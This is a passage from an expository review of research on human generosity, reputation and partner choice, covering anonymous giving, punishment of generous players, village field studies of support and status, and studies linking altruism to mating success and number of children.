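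On this account, people are objecting to apparent dishonesty. Participants in the study by Alcala and colleagues also rated the hospital donor as more deceptive than the advertiser. This penalty would therefore protect honest people from competitors who only pretend to be generous, provided that observers judge motives correctly. In these stories, the researchers told participants the motive, so they did not have to judge it. When people know of no selfish motive, helping usually improves their opinion of the helper. FORRT's *Good deeds gone bad* records a successful replication in which people rated helpers as more altruistic than those who had done something neutral, except for self-interested helpers, whom they rated as less altruistic.

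Suspicion of generous people's motives explains the punishment games less well, because the players in the 16 cities were anonymous and had no reputation to gain. It fits Pleasant and Barclay's experiment better, because any large contribution in front of an observer could have looked like an attempt to be chosen as a partner. Their result could therefore reflect distrust of generous players as well as a wish to lower their standing.

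Raihani and Power (2021), in *No good deed goes unpunished*, describe an experiment in which outsiders could punish players but could not contribute themselves. These outsiders rarely punished high contributors. They could suspect a generous player's motives as easily as other players could, but the player's generosity didn't make them look worse by comparison. The result therefore favours comparison over suspicion as the reason players punish generosity. Revenge could also explain the difference, since outsiders had no earlier punishment to avenge.

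### Hiding good deeds

Someone who expects resentment or suspicion may prefer to give anonymously. Raihani (2014), in *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting*, analysed 3,816 donations by individuals on a British fundraising website, where donors could hide their names but not the amounts. Donors hid their names for only 4.6 per cent of these donations, but did so more often when their gift was in the top or bottom quarter for that appeal.

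Raihani suggests that people who gave large sums anonymously were avoiding the social penalties for standing out, and that such penalties may stop competitive helping from escalating without limit. But donors may also hide large gifts to conceal their wealth or avoid further requests. Even among the largest gifts, most carried a name.

How much people worry about publicity may depend on how easily they can find new partners. In five studies, Li (2022) generally found that people who see less relational mobility around them expect publicised good deeds to do less for their reputation, and are more inclined to hide them. This can be reconciled with Pleasant and Barclay's finding that competition to be chosen led to more attacks, because their observer could pick only one player each round. Losing to a generous rival matters less in a society where people meet potential partners all the time.

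Hidden gifts are hard to explain if generosity is a signal, because a signal that nobody sees cannot attract partners. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) point out that donations are never fully anonymous, since the recipient or a few close friends often know who gave. Anyone who finds out learns that the donor was generous and did not insist on public credit.

In their model, some choosers accept any known donor, while more demanding ones accept only people they know gave in secret. Suppose each kind makes up half of the choosers. Half of all choosers then accept a donor who gives openly. If the most generous people give secretly and 80 per cent of choosers find out, 80 per cent accept them. If only 30 per cent would find out about a moderately generous person's secret gift, that person does better by giving openly. Secret giving then identifies the most generous people, so the demanding choosers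 are right to look for it.

The example assumes that secrets about the most generous people are more likely to get out. Quillien (2019), in *Universal modesty in signal-burying games*, suggests that this could happen if those people were better connected. He also shows that everyone who gives might do so in secret. Suppose 30 per cent of people are very generous and 40 per cent are moderately generous, and a chooser has an 80 per cent chance of discovering a very generous person's secret gift but only a 40 per cent chance of discovering a moderately generous person's. In every 100 people, the chooser would then learn of secret gifts from 24 who are very generous and 16 who are moderately generous, so most discovered gifts would come from the very generous even though there are fewer of them.

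These models show that hidden giving need not contradict signalling theory, but they also make the theory harder to refute, because both public and secret gifts now seem to support it. A better test would be whom donors hide their gifts from. Donors who fear resentment should hide them most carefully from peers and rivals, while donors who are signalling should want the choosiest potential partners to find out.

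People can also infer something about a charity from an anonymous donation. Peacey and Sanders found in *Masked Heroes* that anonymous donations to London Marathon runners tended to be larger than public ones, and that donors gave about 4 per cent more after an anonymous donation than after a public one of the same kind. They explain this with a model in which giving up public credit signals that the charity is good.

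### What the penalties fall on, and what they cost

Participants in these experiments mostly penalised people who gave more than others or seemed to want unearned credit. Honouring trust usually means meeting a standard rather than raising it. Raihani and Power cite research in which people condemned those who broke a promise, but gave no more credit for exceeding a promise than for keeping it. Someone can therefore be known as trustworthy by reliably keeping their word, without outdoing anybody.

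This protection is weaker where dishonesty is normal. A clerk who refuses bribes makes colleagues who take them look bad and may endanger their income. Raihani and Power note that whistleblowers are more likely to be bullied than people who keep quiet. In the 16 cities, too, some of the people punished had contributed the same amount as the person who punished them.

Whether generous people still benefit overall depends partly on who is judging them. Rivals may want to hold them back, but people choosing a partner usually prefer them. In Batistoni's experiment, newcomers nearly always picked the more generous of two helpers. Observers in the joint taking game, however, did not prefer generous people.

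Whether generosity benefits a person also depends on how often others attack them for it. In the earlier signalling example, a generous act left a trustworthy person 1 point better off. A punisher who took away 3 points would cancel the gain from three such acts. Generous people would still benefit on average if fewer than one act in three provoked an attack, assuming the attack did not also damage the person's reputation.

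Attacks are probably easier and safer in these games than outside them, where people can seldom pay $1 to take $3 from someone anonymously. People generally dislike punishers, so attacking a popular person can harm the attacker's reputation. Pleasant and Barclay therefore expect real attacks to be subtle or indirect, which would also make them hard for researchers to count. In four Colombian communities, at least, players gave more to people they rated as generous and were less likely to punish them, according to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*.

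## Field studies of reputation, support and status in small communities

In a village of a few hundred people, a generous person may be a neighbour whose help others need at the next harvest, whereas players in a punishment game can pay to take money from a generous stranger they will never meet. Villagers with no insurance, savings or nearby hospital depend on one another for food, labour and care, so losing others' goodwill can harm them far more than earning less in an experiment harms a student. Researchers can also examine relationships that began long before the study. If generous or trustworthy people in such places got no more support than others, that would be strong evidence against the theory of partner choice.

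*Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship*, a study of student networks, found that students did not gain friends by cooperating, although generous and selfish students tended to avoid each other. Students can perhaps choose their friends for other reasons without losing much. But today's small communities also differ from those of the Stone Age. In one of the Colombian communities described below, many people work for flower-growing companies.

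Researchers usually measure support by asking people who has helped them recently, or whom they would ask for help. The more people name someone, the more central that person is in the support network. To measure reputation, they often show people photographs of their neighbours and ask them to rank the faces or pick out the most generous. Such opinions can be fairly accurate. *Monitoring, reputation, and "greenbeard" reciprocity in a real-life public good game* (Price, 2004) found that among the Shuar of Ecuador, villagers' ratings of how much others cooperated matched objective measures.

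However, people may describe their own relationships too favourably. *The narrow gap between norms and cooperative behaviour* (Thomas, Bårdsen and Næss, 2018) reports that Saami reindeer herders in Norway said everyone they helped also helped them. When the researchers compared the interviewed herders' answers, they could confirm that help went both ways in only 71 per cent of these relationships.

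The direction of help also matters, because someone whom everybody names as a helper may be doing many favours and getting few in return. *Building bigness* examined support among all the adults of two Tamil villages in South India, looking at reputations for generosity, good character, influence and giving advice. It found that a reputation for generosity had the strongest effect on support ties and a reputation for influence the weakest. But a good reputation of any kind was more closely associated with giving help than with getting it, according to LSHTM's *Building Bigness*, a summary of a seminar on the research.

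### Common work in the Andes

Villagers in highland Peru work together on community projects, such as irrigation canals and shared herds. All households benefit, but some put in many more hours than others. The villagers are in much the same position as players in a public goods game, except that their work is tiring and sometimes risky.

Lyle and Smith (2014), in *The reputational and social network benefits of prosociality in an Andean community*, used interviews and observation to study what people got in return for working hard on community projects. People who contributed more had better reputations as reliable, hard workers, and their neighbours considered them the most respected, influential and generous people in the community. Household heads with better reputations had more support partners, and households with larger support networks had fewer symptoms of illness.

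This study covers more of the theory than most experiments do, because it links helpful acts to reputation, reputation to partners, and partners to something that could affect survival. In the dissertation behind the study, *Collective Action, Reputation, and Social Support Networks in the Andes*, Lyle (2013) also reports that people with better reputations were relatively good at returning help. Returning help is closer to trustworthiness than generosity is, so this finding suggests that neighbours were right to rely on a person's reputation.

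Health could also explain part of the pattern. Someone who is often ill cannot dig canals all day and has less to offer as a partner, so good health may be a cause of hard work and a large network as well as a result. Lyle controlled for relatives, dependants and household herd size when analysing health, but these controls do not establish the direction of causation.

We also do not know exactly what neighbours learn from watching someone work. Lyle and Smith suggest that they could be learning about willingness to cooperate, knowledge, skill or physical strength. A farmer who needs help with his potatoes might want the strongest worker on the canal whether or not she is honest. The study measured the work in hours and the benefits in partners and symptoms, so it cannot show whether the hardest workers gained more than they gave up.

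### Helpful people and competent people

In 2015, Macfarlan and Lyle tried to separate willingness from ability by comparing the Peruvian village with Bwa Mawego, a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica. They measured people's reputations for helping others and for economic competence. In Dominica, they looked at who hired whom, who exchanged labour and who formed couples. In Peru, they looked at the size of people's networks for farm work and health advice.

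Some behaviour improved both reputations, but each reputation also depended on things that did not affect the other. Competence affected cooperation in more of these settings than helpfulness did, unlike in the questionnaires and games in which people cared more about a partner's willingness to help than about ability. One possible reason is that an experimenter can design a game so that a stingy partner is almost worthless, whereas in a village an incompetent partner may ruin a crop, and relatives and neighbours can press a competent one to do a fair share.

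People can also become respected for what they know. In Lyle's research, villagers who knew about traditional medicines were among the most respected in the community. Their knowledge benefits others only if they share it, so their reputation may reflect both their ability and their willingness to help.

Macfarlan's *Cooperative behaviour and prosocial reputation dynamics in a Dominican village* tracked people's reputations for 20 months. A reputation for helpfulness depended on how many different people someone had helped with their work, not on how many times they had helped. A man who helps ten neighbours once each should therefore have a better reputation than one who helps the same neighbour ten times. People's reputations changed with their behaviour, but still partly reflected their earlier reputations.

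Neither image scoring nor the standing rule could explain these reputations. Image scoring, for example, would rate the two men equally, because each has helped ten times. A simple explanation for the difference is that ten people can speak well of the second man from experience. But people who want a partner they can depend on for years might learn more from the neighbour the first man helped ten times.

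An act that helps nobody can still make someone seem helpful. *Religiosity and gender bias structure social networks* describes a village where going on distant pilgrimages improved people's reputations for every helpful trait studied. Daily religious practice made people seem devout but did not necessarily improve their reputations in other ways. Either the pilgrims really are more helpful or their neighbours take a long journey as evidence of good character.

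The reputation that matters may depend on who is choosing. In Macfarlan's *The logic of labor exchange in a Dominican village*, a study of bay oil distillation, a reputation for altruism mattered in partnerships between men, while women were more likely to have relationships with men known for hard work. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, a review, notes that much of the research on status and leadership across cultures has covered only men. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Chabu of Ethiopia, women's reputations depend less on dominance and knowledge than men's do. The review suggests that a reputation for generosity may be especially valuable to women.

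### Gifts, theft and punishment in Colombia

Support networks show who helps whom, but people may help a neighbour because others are watching. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Daniel Redhead, Cody Ross and others avoided this problem by letting people treat their neighbours well or badly in secret. They ran three games with 496 adults in four rural communities, one each on the coast, in the lowland rainforest, in the highlands and on the high plain (the altiplano) near the capital.

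Each player saw photographs of the other adults in the community. In the giving game, players had coins worth between $5 and $8 and could put them on their own photograph or on other people's. In the taking game, a coin lay on every photograph, and players could leave it there or keep it. In the punishment game, players had about $3 and could spend it to reduce other people's earnings. Every 1,000 pesos they spent removed 4,000. Players knew who was in each photograph, but nobody found out who had given them money, taken it or punished them. Players also marked the photographs of people they considered especially generous or selfish.

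The table shows how a person's general reputation for generosity correlated with how the rest of the community treated them. The statistical model accounted for how particular pairs of people regarded and treated each other.

| Community | Players | Gifts received | Money taken by others | Punishment received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | 186 | 0.59 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| Lowland | 154 | 0.66 | −0.21 | 0.05 (unclear) |
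| Highland | 45 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.13 (unclear) |
| Altiplano | 111 | 0.52 | −0.43 | 0.13 (unclear) |

People known for generosity received more gifts and lost less money in all four communities. But their reputation did not clearly protect them from punishment in any community, and on the coast they were punished more than others were.

This seems odd because, in three of the communities, including the coastal one, players were less likely to punish people they personally considered generous. But neighbours did not always agree about who was generous. In the coastal and altiplano communities, people whom many neighbours called generous tended to be called selfish by many others. The researchers suggest that some of them may be well-off villagers who are generous to only part of the community. Envy or rivalry could also be the cause, as in the laboratory games where players punished generous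 people. The coastal players who punished most also tended to take more and give less, and the researchers think they may have been poorer people trying to bring richer neighbours down.

A reputation for selfishness had a much stronger effect on punishment, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.84 in the three larger communities. Punishment was too rare in the highland community to tell us much. So most villagers may gain more by not seeming selfish than by seeming unusually generous. This would favour people who simply meet their obligations, as trustworthy people do.

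Because the games were secret, we can also check whether reputations were deserved. People were more likely to have marked someone as generous if that person gave them money in the game, without knowing about the gift (correlations of 0.63 to 0.72). People therefore seem to judge quite well who is generous to them, though not necessarily how the same person treats others.

But the gifts do not clearly show partner choice, because recipients never learned who had given them money, so nobody could use a gift to win a generous partner. Players may have been rewarding people for past help or favouring their friends, and friends may think each other generous because they are friends. The researchers also think that the poorest villagers seemed selfish because they had little to give away, and that some players gave them money because they needed it.

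### Prestige and dominance

People can also get their way by frightening others. Psychologists distinguish prestige, the deference people freely give to those who can benefit them, from dominance, the deference they give out of fear. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in the same Colombian communities. Residents marked the photographs of people they considered respectable or dominant, and of those they trusted, distrusted, liked or feared.

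People with more prestige had more friends, and more of their neighbours trusted and liked them. They also received more gifts and lost less money in the taking game. Dominant people also tended to have more friends and receive more gifts, but these advantages were smaller, and more people distrusted, feared and punished them. In the small highland community, where few people seemed dominant, they didn't have even these advantages.

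Prestigious people tended to give money to those who respected them (correlations of 0.40 to 0.65). Except in the highland community, dominant people also tended to give to those who considered them dominant, but the correlations were weaker (0.12 to 0.16). Redhead and colleagues suggest that dominant people give selectively to keep some supporters.

People's total earnings across the three games come close to a test of whether status pays. More prestigious people earned more from their neighbours' decisions, and more dominant people earned less, counting the money that others gave or left them minus what they lost through punishment. Neither kind of status was strongly related to what people earned from their own decisions, such as keeping or taking coins. Prestigious people therefore did not offset their gains in these games by being more generous than everyone else.

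That is a better result than generous players got in many laboratory experiments, but the games began after people had earned their reputations. A respected woman may have spent years lending tools and cooking for neighbours before she received a few extra coins in the games. The researchers also measured whether people trusted a player, but not whether that player would betray their trust for profit.

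### Whether generosity or status comes first

Suppose a village headman is generous and many people are willing to help him. His generosity may have won him his position and his supporters, but there are other explanations. He may be generous because his position gives him more food to share. His neighbours may notice his good deeds more than other people's, or he may feel that he has to give to justify his position. Others may work with him because his company raises their own standing. Each of these would link generosity with status and support even if generosity had never helped anyone gain status or support.

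Hardy and Van Vugt's experiment with randomly chosen leaders suggested that status can make people more generous. Most field studies measure status and cooperation only once, so they cannot show whether cooperation raises status or status increases cooperation.

von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues (2019), in *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society*, therefore followed the men of one Tsimane village for eight years. In 2009, 2014 and 2017, men listed those who had shared food with them in the past six months or helped them with hunting, fishing or farming. About two weeks later, a random third of them ranked photographs of the other men by how much respect they had and how much their opinions counted in village debates. The rankings seem to have measured something real, because men who ranked higher for influence also spoke more often at village meetings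 (correlations of .53 in 2009 and .67 in 2014).

Men were slightly more likely to name higher-status men as partners. Each step up a ten-step scale of status multiplied the odds of being named by 1.06, while close kinship multiplied them by 1.81. A man's odds of naming another were 4.59 times as high if the other had already named him, and 4.17 times as high if the other was a partner of one of his partners. Strength and size had a modest effect of their own, while income had no clear effect.

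The figure for status covers only one step on the scale, whereas the figure for kinship compares men who are close relatives with men who are not. If each step has the same effect, a man at the top of the scale has about 1.7 times the odds of a man at the bottom, which is close to the effect of kinship. However, the margin of error is wide, and the difference between top and bottom could be anywhere from almost nothing to about threefold.

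The lists also recorded help a man had given, not help he had received. The study therefore found that higher-status men were more likely to help others, or at least to be named as helpers. Higher-status men in this village also named more men who had helped them. In a second Tsimane village, where the researchers collected data only once, status also went with giving help, but higher-status men named fewer helpers.

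A man's status also tended to rise if he cooperated with higher-status partners. His odds of moving up were 1.20 times as high for each step up in his partners' average status. Von Rueden and colleagues doubt that this was simply a reward for helping many people, because the average status of a man's partners predicted his rise about as well as their combined status did. He may have gained useful information or allies from his partners, or more people may have noticed his good deeds because he worked with someone important.

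Influence therefore seems to run in both directions, so when researchers find a link between cooperation and status at a single moment, they cannot assume that generosity produced the status. Following people over time helps establish which came first, but it does not rule out other causes. A young man who becomes a skilled hunter may gain respect one year and partners the next, and his skill may explain both. The researchers also did not measure the men's trustworthiness, so the study shows how status and partnerships develop together, but not what honesty contributes to either.

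Hard times can also change the pattern. In 2014, when a catastrophic flood destroyed crops, men named an average of 3.4 partners, down from 7.8 in 2009. The researchers suggest that the men may have had too little food to share widely, or been unable to travel far, and so concentrated on helping relatives. A good reputation with distant neighbours may therefore help least when a disaster affects everyone.

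### Groups that seldom change and camps that often do

If partner choice explains why a good reputation is valuable, the value of a reputation should depend on how easily people can change partners. Saami herders have little opportunity to change partners in winter. They work in herding groups called *siidas*, and almost nobody in the district that Thomas and colleagues studied had moved to a new winter group in the previous 15 years.

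The researchers gave each of 30 herders 35 litres of petrol, which herders need for their work, and asked them to give it all away to other herders in secret. They made 76 gifts to 44 people. Herders received more gifts if more of their peers had named them as helpful, but the relationship was weak. Belonging to the same siida, or herding group, mattered much more in everyday cooperation. The odds that one herder would name another as a partner were about nine times as high if both belonged to the same siida.

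This fits the idea that reputation matters less when people rarely change partners, but it is not strong evidence for it. The sample was small, and the researchers had to infer a herder's reputation from how many others named him or her as a helper. They had also planned to ask how influential people were, but dropped the question because it made the herders uncomfortable. Herders could not keep the petrol for themselves, so the game showed whom they favoured but not what they would give up for them.

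The Hadza are much freer to choose whom they live with. They change camps about six times a year on average, so they could easily avoid selfish people and seek out generous ones. But the honey games described earlier provided little evidence that people who contributed similar amounts were more likely to live together later. If cooperators had been seeking one another out, they should have ended up in the same camps more often.

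The Hadza's stated preferences have varied between studies. In Smith's earlier research, they only weakly preferred campmates of good character, and more strongly preferred men who were good hunters. Smith and Apicella, in *Partner choice in human evolution*, later reported findings that contrasted with data from nearly a decade before, in which the Hadza showed no preference for more cooperative campmates. In 2019, Hadza who had been to school, had a job or lived in a village seemed to care more about generosity than others did, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

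*Hadza hunter–gatherers with greater exposure to other cultures share more* (2022) also supports the idea that contact with other cultures matters. In the study, 92 Hadza ranked their campmates on generosity and foraging ability and then shared resources with them. Those with more exposure to other cultures gave more to campmates they considered generous. People who deal with shops, employers and strangers may have more to gain from judging a partner's character than people who can count on everyone in camp to share. A preference that varies this much with experience is hard to explain as a fixed product of natural selection, though selection could have produced an ability to learn which qualities matter locally.

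### Support in sickness

Help may be most valuable when people can give nothing back. Michael Gurven and colleagues reported in 2000 that among the Ache of Paraguay, generous food producers got more help when they were ill or injured. Raihani and Power cite this as one of several field studies in which generous people were more likely to receive help.

A hunter with a broken leg cannot threaten to withhold meat from people who don't feed him, and he cannot easily find new partners because he has nothing to offer for the moment. If people feed him anyway, his earlier generosity has worked as a kind of insurance. This could matter a great deal for fitness, since food during a few weeks of illness may save a life, while the same amount in a good year might make little difference.

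But the camp may be acting in its own interest as well as repaying a debt. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* notes that successful hunters who share form more profitable relationships than those who do not. Everyone who eats a generous hunter's meat benefits if he recovers, so they have a reason to feed him whether or not they want to reward generosity.

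Good standing does not always seem to bring better health. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* (Fedurek, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023) found that popular men and men with a reputation for good hunting had about the same level of the stress hormone cortisol in their hair as other men. The team had earlier found that cortisol was also unrelated to popularity or foraging reputation among Hadza women. The study of men covered only 60 people, and because they wear their hair short, it measured stress over just the previous month or two. It also did not measure generosity or trustworthiness.

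Fedurek and colleagues suggest that status may make little difference to stress among the Hadza because they share food so widely. If everyone in camp eats when one hunter succeeds, men with poor reputations eat too. The Peruvian households with large support networks may have been healthier partly because support there depends more on whom a household knows. To find out whether people feed injured hunters to reward past generosity or to protect their own supply of food, researchers could compare the help given to hunters who are likely to recover with the help given to those who will never hunt again. Only people who reward past generosity would have a reason to keep feeding hunters who won't recover.

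## Mating success and number of children

A hunter's generosity may lead his camp to feed him when he is ill, but natural selection favours generosity only if generous people leave more surviving children. Some researchers studying this link ask people what they want in a spouse or lover, others count sexual partners and call the number mating success, and only a few count children.

The number of surviving children is the closest measure of fitness, because it reflects both births and deaths. The number of partners is a poor substitute where people use contraception, since a man with many partners may have fewer children than a man with one. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* explains that researchers often count partners in industrialised countries because they assume that men with more partners had more children in the past. Stated preferences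 are an even less direct measure, because people may not get the kind of partner they want.

### Whom people find attractive

Phillips, Barnard and colleagues (2008), in *Do humans prefer altruistic mates?*, developed a questionnaire on how much people want a mate who helps others. Women scored higher than men in all three samples, each of 340 to 398 people. A study of 170 couples also found some evidence that people choose their mates on this basis.

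*Altruism predicts mating success in humans* (Arnocky, Piche and colleagues, 2017) describes a less direct study from 2010, in which Pat Barclay had young men and women read invented dating advertisements, some of which suggested that the writer was altruistic. Both sexes preferred altruists for a long relationship, and women also preferred them for a single date. Altruism made no difference for a one-night stand. Other studies have had mixed results for brief relationships, and some have found that women prefer altruistic men for those too.

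Partner choice theory predicts a stronger preference for unselfish partners in long relationships, because a selfish partner can do much more harm over 15 years of raising children than in one evening.

Evidence from actual marriages is harder to interpret. In rural Senegal, Tognetti and colleagues found that cooperative men tended to be married to cooperative women. One explanation is that cooperative people may be in such demand that they can choose one another. But Arnocky and colleagues point out that the same pattern would appear if cooperative people married each other because nobody else wanted them. Husbands and wives may also become more alike after they marry.

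### Giving in front of potential mates

If generosity attracts mates, people should give more when a potential mate is watching, and more still when they have a rival. In *Competitive helping in online giving* (2015), Nichola Raihani and Sarah Smith looked for this pattern on the fundraising pages of runners in the 2014 London Marathon, where donors could see what others had given. They examined how people responded to an unusually large donation. According to Pro Bono Australia, 668 of the 2,561 pages they reviewed were suitable for the analysis.

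Donors gave about £10 more on average after seeing a large gift. According to GBH's *Men strive to give more to charity when the fundraiser is cute* (2015), men gave £28 more when the large gift came from another man and the fundraiser was an attractive woman, meaning one whose photograph raters had placed in the top quarter. This increase was about four times as large as when the fundraiser was a man or a less attractive woman, or when the large gift came from a woman. Women did not compete in this way over attractive men.

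The men's response depended on both the fundraiser and the rival, so they were not just following a generous example or favouring attractive women. But a large gift may signal wealth as much as kindness, and neither would show that the donor keeps his promises. In a commentary on the study, Rozen (2015) asks whether the donors "get the girl" and answers that they probably do not, though nobody followed them to find out.

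Experiments have found similar differences between men and women. *Men increase time spent on a charitable task* (Farmer and Farrelly, 2021) describes a laboratory game by Tognetti and colleagues in which single men contributed more to a group fund when their group included other men and at least one woman. Men in relationships did not, and neither did women. The contrast between single and attached men supports the idea that the extra giving was courtship.

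Farmer and Farrelly's experiment used a website that donates ten grains of rice for each vocabulary question a visitor answers correctly. Before playing, the participants, 67 men and 71 women, saw a leader board. Some saw a board set up by people of the opposite sex that listed only people of the participant's own sex. Others saw names that could belong to either sex. Men reported earning an average of 781 grains with the first kind of board and 437 with the second. Women reported averages of 311 and 204, a difference that could have been due to chance.

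The first board introduced female observers and male rivals together, so the men may only have wanted to beat other men. Participants also reported their own scores, so a man who wanted to impress women could have typed in a higher number without answering more questions.

### Whether altruists have more partners

Arnocky and colleagues tested whether altruists actually have more mating success. They surveyed two samples of young Canadians, mostly students. People in the first sample reported how often they had done things like giving blood, giving directions to a stranger or pushing a stranger's car out of the snow. People in the second had a chance to win $100 and could promise part of any winnings to charity, which about 65 per cent did.

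In the first sample, men who scored one point higher on the 0-to-4 altruism scale reported about six more lifetime sexual partners (standardised effect .40, which can be read roughly like a correlation). In the second sample, men who promised money to charity reported about three more partners than men who did not (standardised effect .18). Women's altruism had no clear relation to their lifetime number of partners in either sample. The analyses controlled for age and personality, and in the second sample also for narcissism and the tendency to give self-flattering answers.

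Judd, Mills and Allen (2022), in *Altruism does not predict mating success in humans*, repeated the questionnaire study with 445 people and found no relationship between altruism and any of the original four outcomes. Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Contrary to prior findings*, reports that the participants were unmarried Australians. Judd and colleagues suggested that Australians might value altruism less than Canadians do, or that their study had missed a real effect by chance. They are unlikely to have missed an effect as large as the one in the first Canadian sample, because 116 men are enough to detect a correlation of .40 almost every time, but they could easily have missed a much weaker one.

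The original researchers (Arnocky, Davis and colleagues, 2023) then reanalysed the Australian data in *Actually, It Does*. They reported that Judd and colleagues had made errors in coding and analysis, and that correcting these errors produced positive results. They also disputed that the Australian study was a direct replication.

| | Canadian questionnaire sample | Canadian donation sample | Australian sample |
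|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 105 men, 192 women | 189 men, 335 women | 116 men, 329 women |
| Measure of altruism | Self-reported helpful acts | Promising part of a possible prize | Self-reported altruism |
| Feeling attractive to the opposite sex | Higher in altruists | No clear link | No link; positive on reanalysis |
| Lifetime sexual partners | More in altruistic men | More in altruistic men | No link; positive on reanalysis, but weaker after allowing for age and personality |
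| Casual partners | More in altruistic men | More in altruists of both sexes | No link; positive on reanalysis, but weaker after allowing for age and personality |
| Frequency of sex with current partner | Weak link | No link | No link; positive on reanalysis |

Even the corrected Australian results do not match the original Canadian ones very well. In Canada, the number of partners was the more dependable finding, and the frequency of sex in a relationship was not clearly related to altruism after the researchers controlled for age and personality. In the Australian reanalysis, this pattern was reversed. FORRT's atlas of replications still lists the Australian study as a failed replication in its entry *Altruism predicts mating success in humans*. It would be fairer to call the question unsettled until a team with no stake in the dispute collects new data.

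In the reanalysis, controlling for age and extraversion weakened the link with the number of partners most. Older people have had more time to give blood and to have affairs. Outgoing people meet more strangers, so they have more chances to help people and to find sexual partners. All the participants also reported their own sexual histories, and men tend to exaggerate theirs.

The number of partners a person has had is an especially bad measure of whether trustworthiness pays, because cheating on a partner raises the number and keeping a promise to be faithful stops it from rising. The length of relationships would be a more suitable measure. *A matter of time*, a study based on Finland's population registers, records separately how many partners people have lived with and how many years they spent with them.

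### Children in large surveys

Surveys that ask about children come closer to measuring fitness. *Generosity pays* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2018) analysed four large data sets from the United States and Europe, two of which followed the same people over time. It measured prosociality by attitudes, such as how important people thought it was to help others, and by reported behaviour, such as giving money or time.

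According to Stockholm University, where Kimmo Eriksson works, the least selfish people had the most children in both the American and the European data, while moderately unselfish people had the highest salaries. Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids* reports that moderately prosocial people earned most in the two data sets from a single point in time, but that in a 14-year American panel, the most altruistic quarter had the most children and the highest incomes. In a British panel, people who gave more money and time in 2010 had larger increases in income and number of children by 2016.

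Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, measured the strength of the relationship, which a ranking of groups does not show. They asked 2,367 Dutch adults the same three questions about helping others that Eriksson and colleagues had used in their first study. More prosocial people had more children, but the correlation was only .08, and it fell to .04 after adjusting for age and sex. Someone whose prosociality is one standard deviation above average would therefore have roughly 0.05 more children than someone of average prosociality.

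The Dutch participants also divided points with a stranger in the slider test, and their choices were unrelated to how many children they had. The small link with the questionnaire may therefore reflect how people describe themselves rather than how they treat a stranger when sharing means giving up points. People who gave more prosocial answers to the questionnaire also did not have higher personal or household incomes, unlike in the earlier research.

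The same survey shows that having more sexual partners does not necessarily mean having more children. Greedier people reported slightly more partners but had fewer children and shorter relationships, partly because they tended to be younger.

Several things other than partner choice could explain why prosocial people have more children. Parents may become more helpful because they have children, for instance by volunteering at a school or coaching a football team. Religion may encourage both charity and large families. And people who dislike making sacrifices may not want children.

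The panels make the first explanation less likely, because Eriksson's team measured altruism before the additional children were born. They do not rule it out, as couples who plan a large family may get involved in their neighbourhood beforehand. Religion could also still explain the link, since it could have made people generous in 2010 and led them to have another child in 2014. A comparison of equally religious people who wanted the same number of children would be more informative.

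Eriksson and colleagues suggest that selfish people have worse relationships, and so fewer opportunities to have children. This explanation is the closest to partner choice, but Eriksson told PsyPost (*Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money*) that their data could not test it. Another team member, Brent Simpson, questioned whether having more children is really so unselfish.

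*The Association between Pro-Social Attitude and Reproductive Success* (Fieder and Huber, 2012) used records on 2,545 men and 2,967 women who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Men who had done voluntary work in the ten years before a 2004 survey had more children than other men, while women who had done so had fewer children than other women. But by the time of the survey these people were in their sixties and had finished having children, so the size of their families may have affected whether they volunteered. Fieder and Huber acknowledge that fathers of large families may be drawn into voluntary work, and that mothers and grandmothers may have no time for it.

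The contrast between the sexes is also less striking in their statistical model, which allows for education, income and marital status. In that model, male volunteers had about 9 per cent more children than other men, while female volunteers had almost exactly as many as other women. Well-educated people volunteered more and had fewer children, which may be why female volunteers seemed to have smaller families.

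### Status and networks in small societies

People in many small-scale societies have little access to contraception, so social success is more likely to affect how many children they have. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined research on men's status and reproduction. It examined whether status mattered less among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian than farmers and herders. If so, status might have mattered little for reproduction during most of human evolution.

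Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that the effect of status did not differ significantly by whether people lived by foraging, gardening, herding or farming, or by how researchers had measured status. High-status men gained mainly through higher fertility, and less through the wellbeing of their children. This suggests that status helped men more in finding wives and having children than in keeping those children alive.

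The measures of status included physical strength, hunting ability, wealth and political influence. A man can have all of these without being honest, and strength and wealth can win deference through fear or dependence. A link between status and number of children therefore does not show that others trusted these men.

Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, researchers have separated prestige from dominance, which they measure by a man's ability to win fights. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, both dominant and prestigious men had more children within marriage than other men of their age, but only the prestigious men's children were more likely to survive. Prestigious men married women who had started having children younger, and this seemed to be the main reason for their success. Their prestige came from leadership, public speaking, hunting and skill in dealing with markets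 and towns. Both kinds of high-status men also had more extramarital affairs, so fidelity does not explain their success.

Popularity may be a better indicator than status of whether others choose someone as a partner. *Polygyny without wealth* concerns the BaYaka, foragers in the Congo rainforest who have little property to inherit or use to pay for wives. Men favoured by more of their campmates in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives, and men with several wives had more living children for their age. Few other studies link popularity to reproduction. But a man with two wives also has two sets of in-laws who might give him gifts, so his marriages could explain his popularity.

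Page, Chaudhary and colleagues (2017), in *Hunter-Gatherer Social Networks and Reproductive Success*, studied mothers instead, 38 from the BaYaka and 39 from the Agta, who are foragers in the Philippines. Everyone in camp wore a small device that recorded every two minutes who was within about three metres. The researchers used roughly a week of these records to map who spent time near whom, then compared each mother's position in this network with her number of living children, allowing for her age.

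In both populations, mothers whose position connected different parts of the camp had more living children. This was true for two measures of position. Betweenness is how often a person lies on the shortest chain of contacts between two others, and closeness is how few steps a person needs to reach everyone else. Mothers who spent time near many different people did not have more children, and among the Agta they had fewer.

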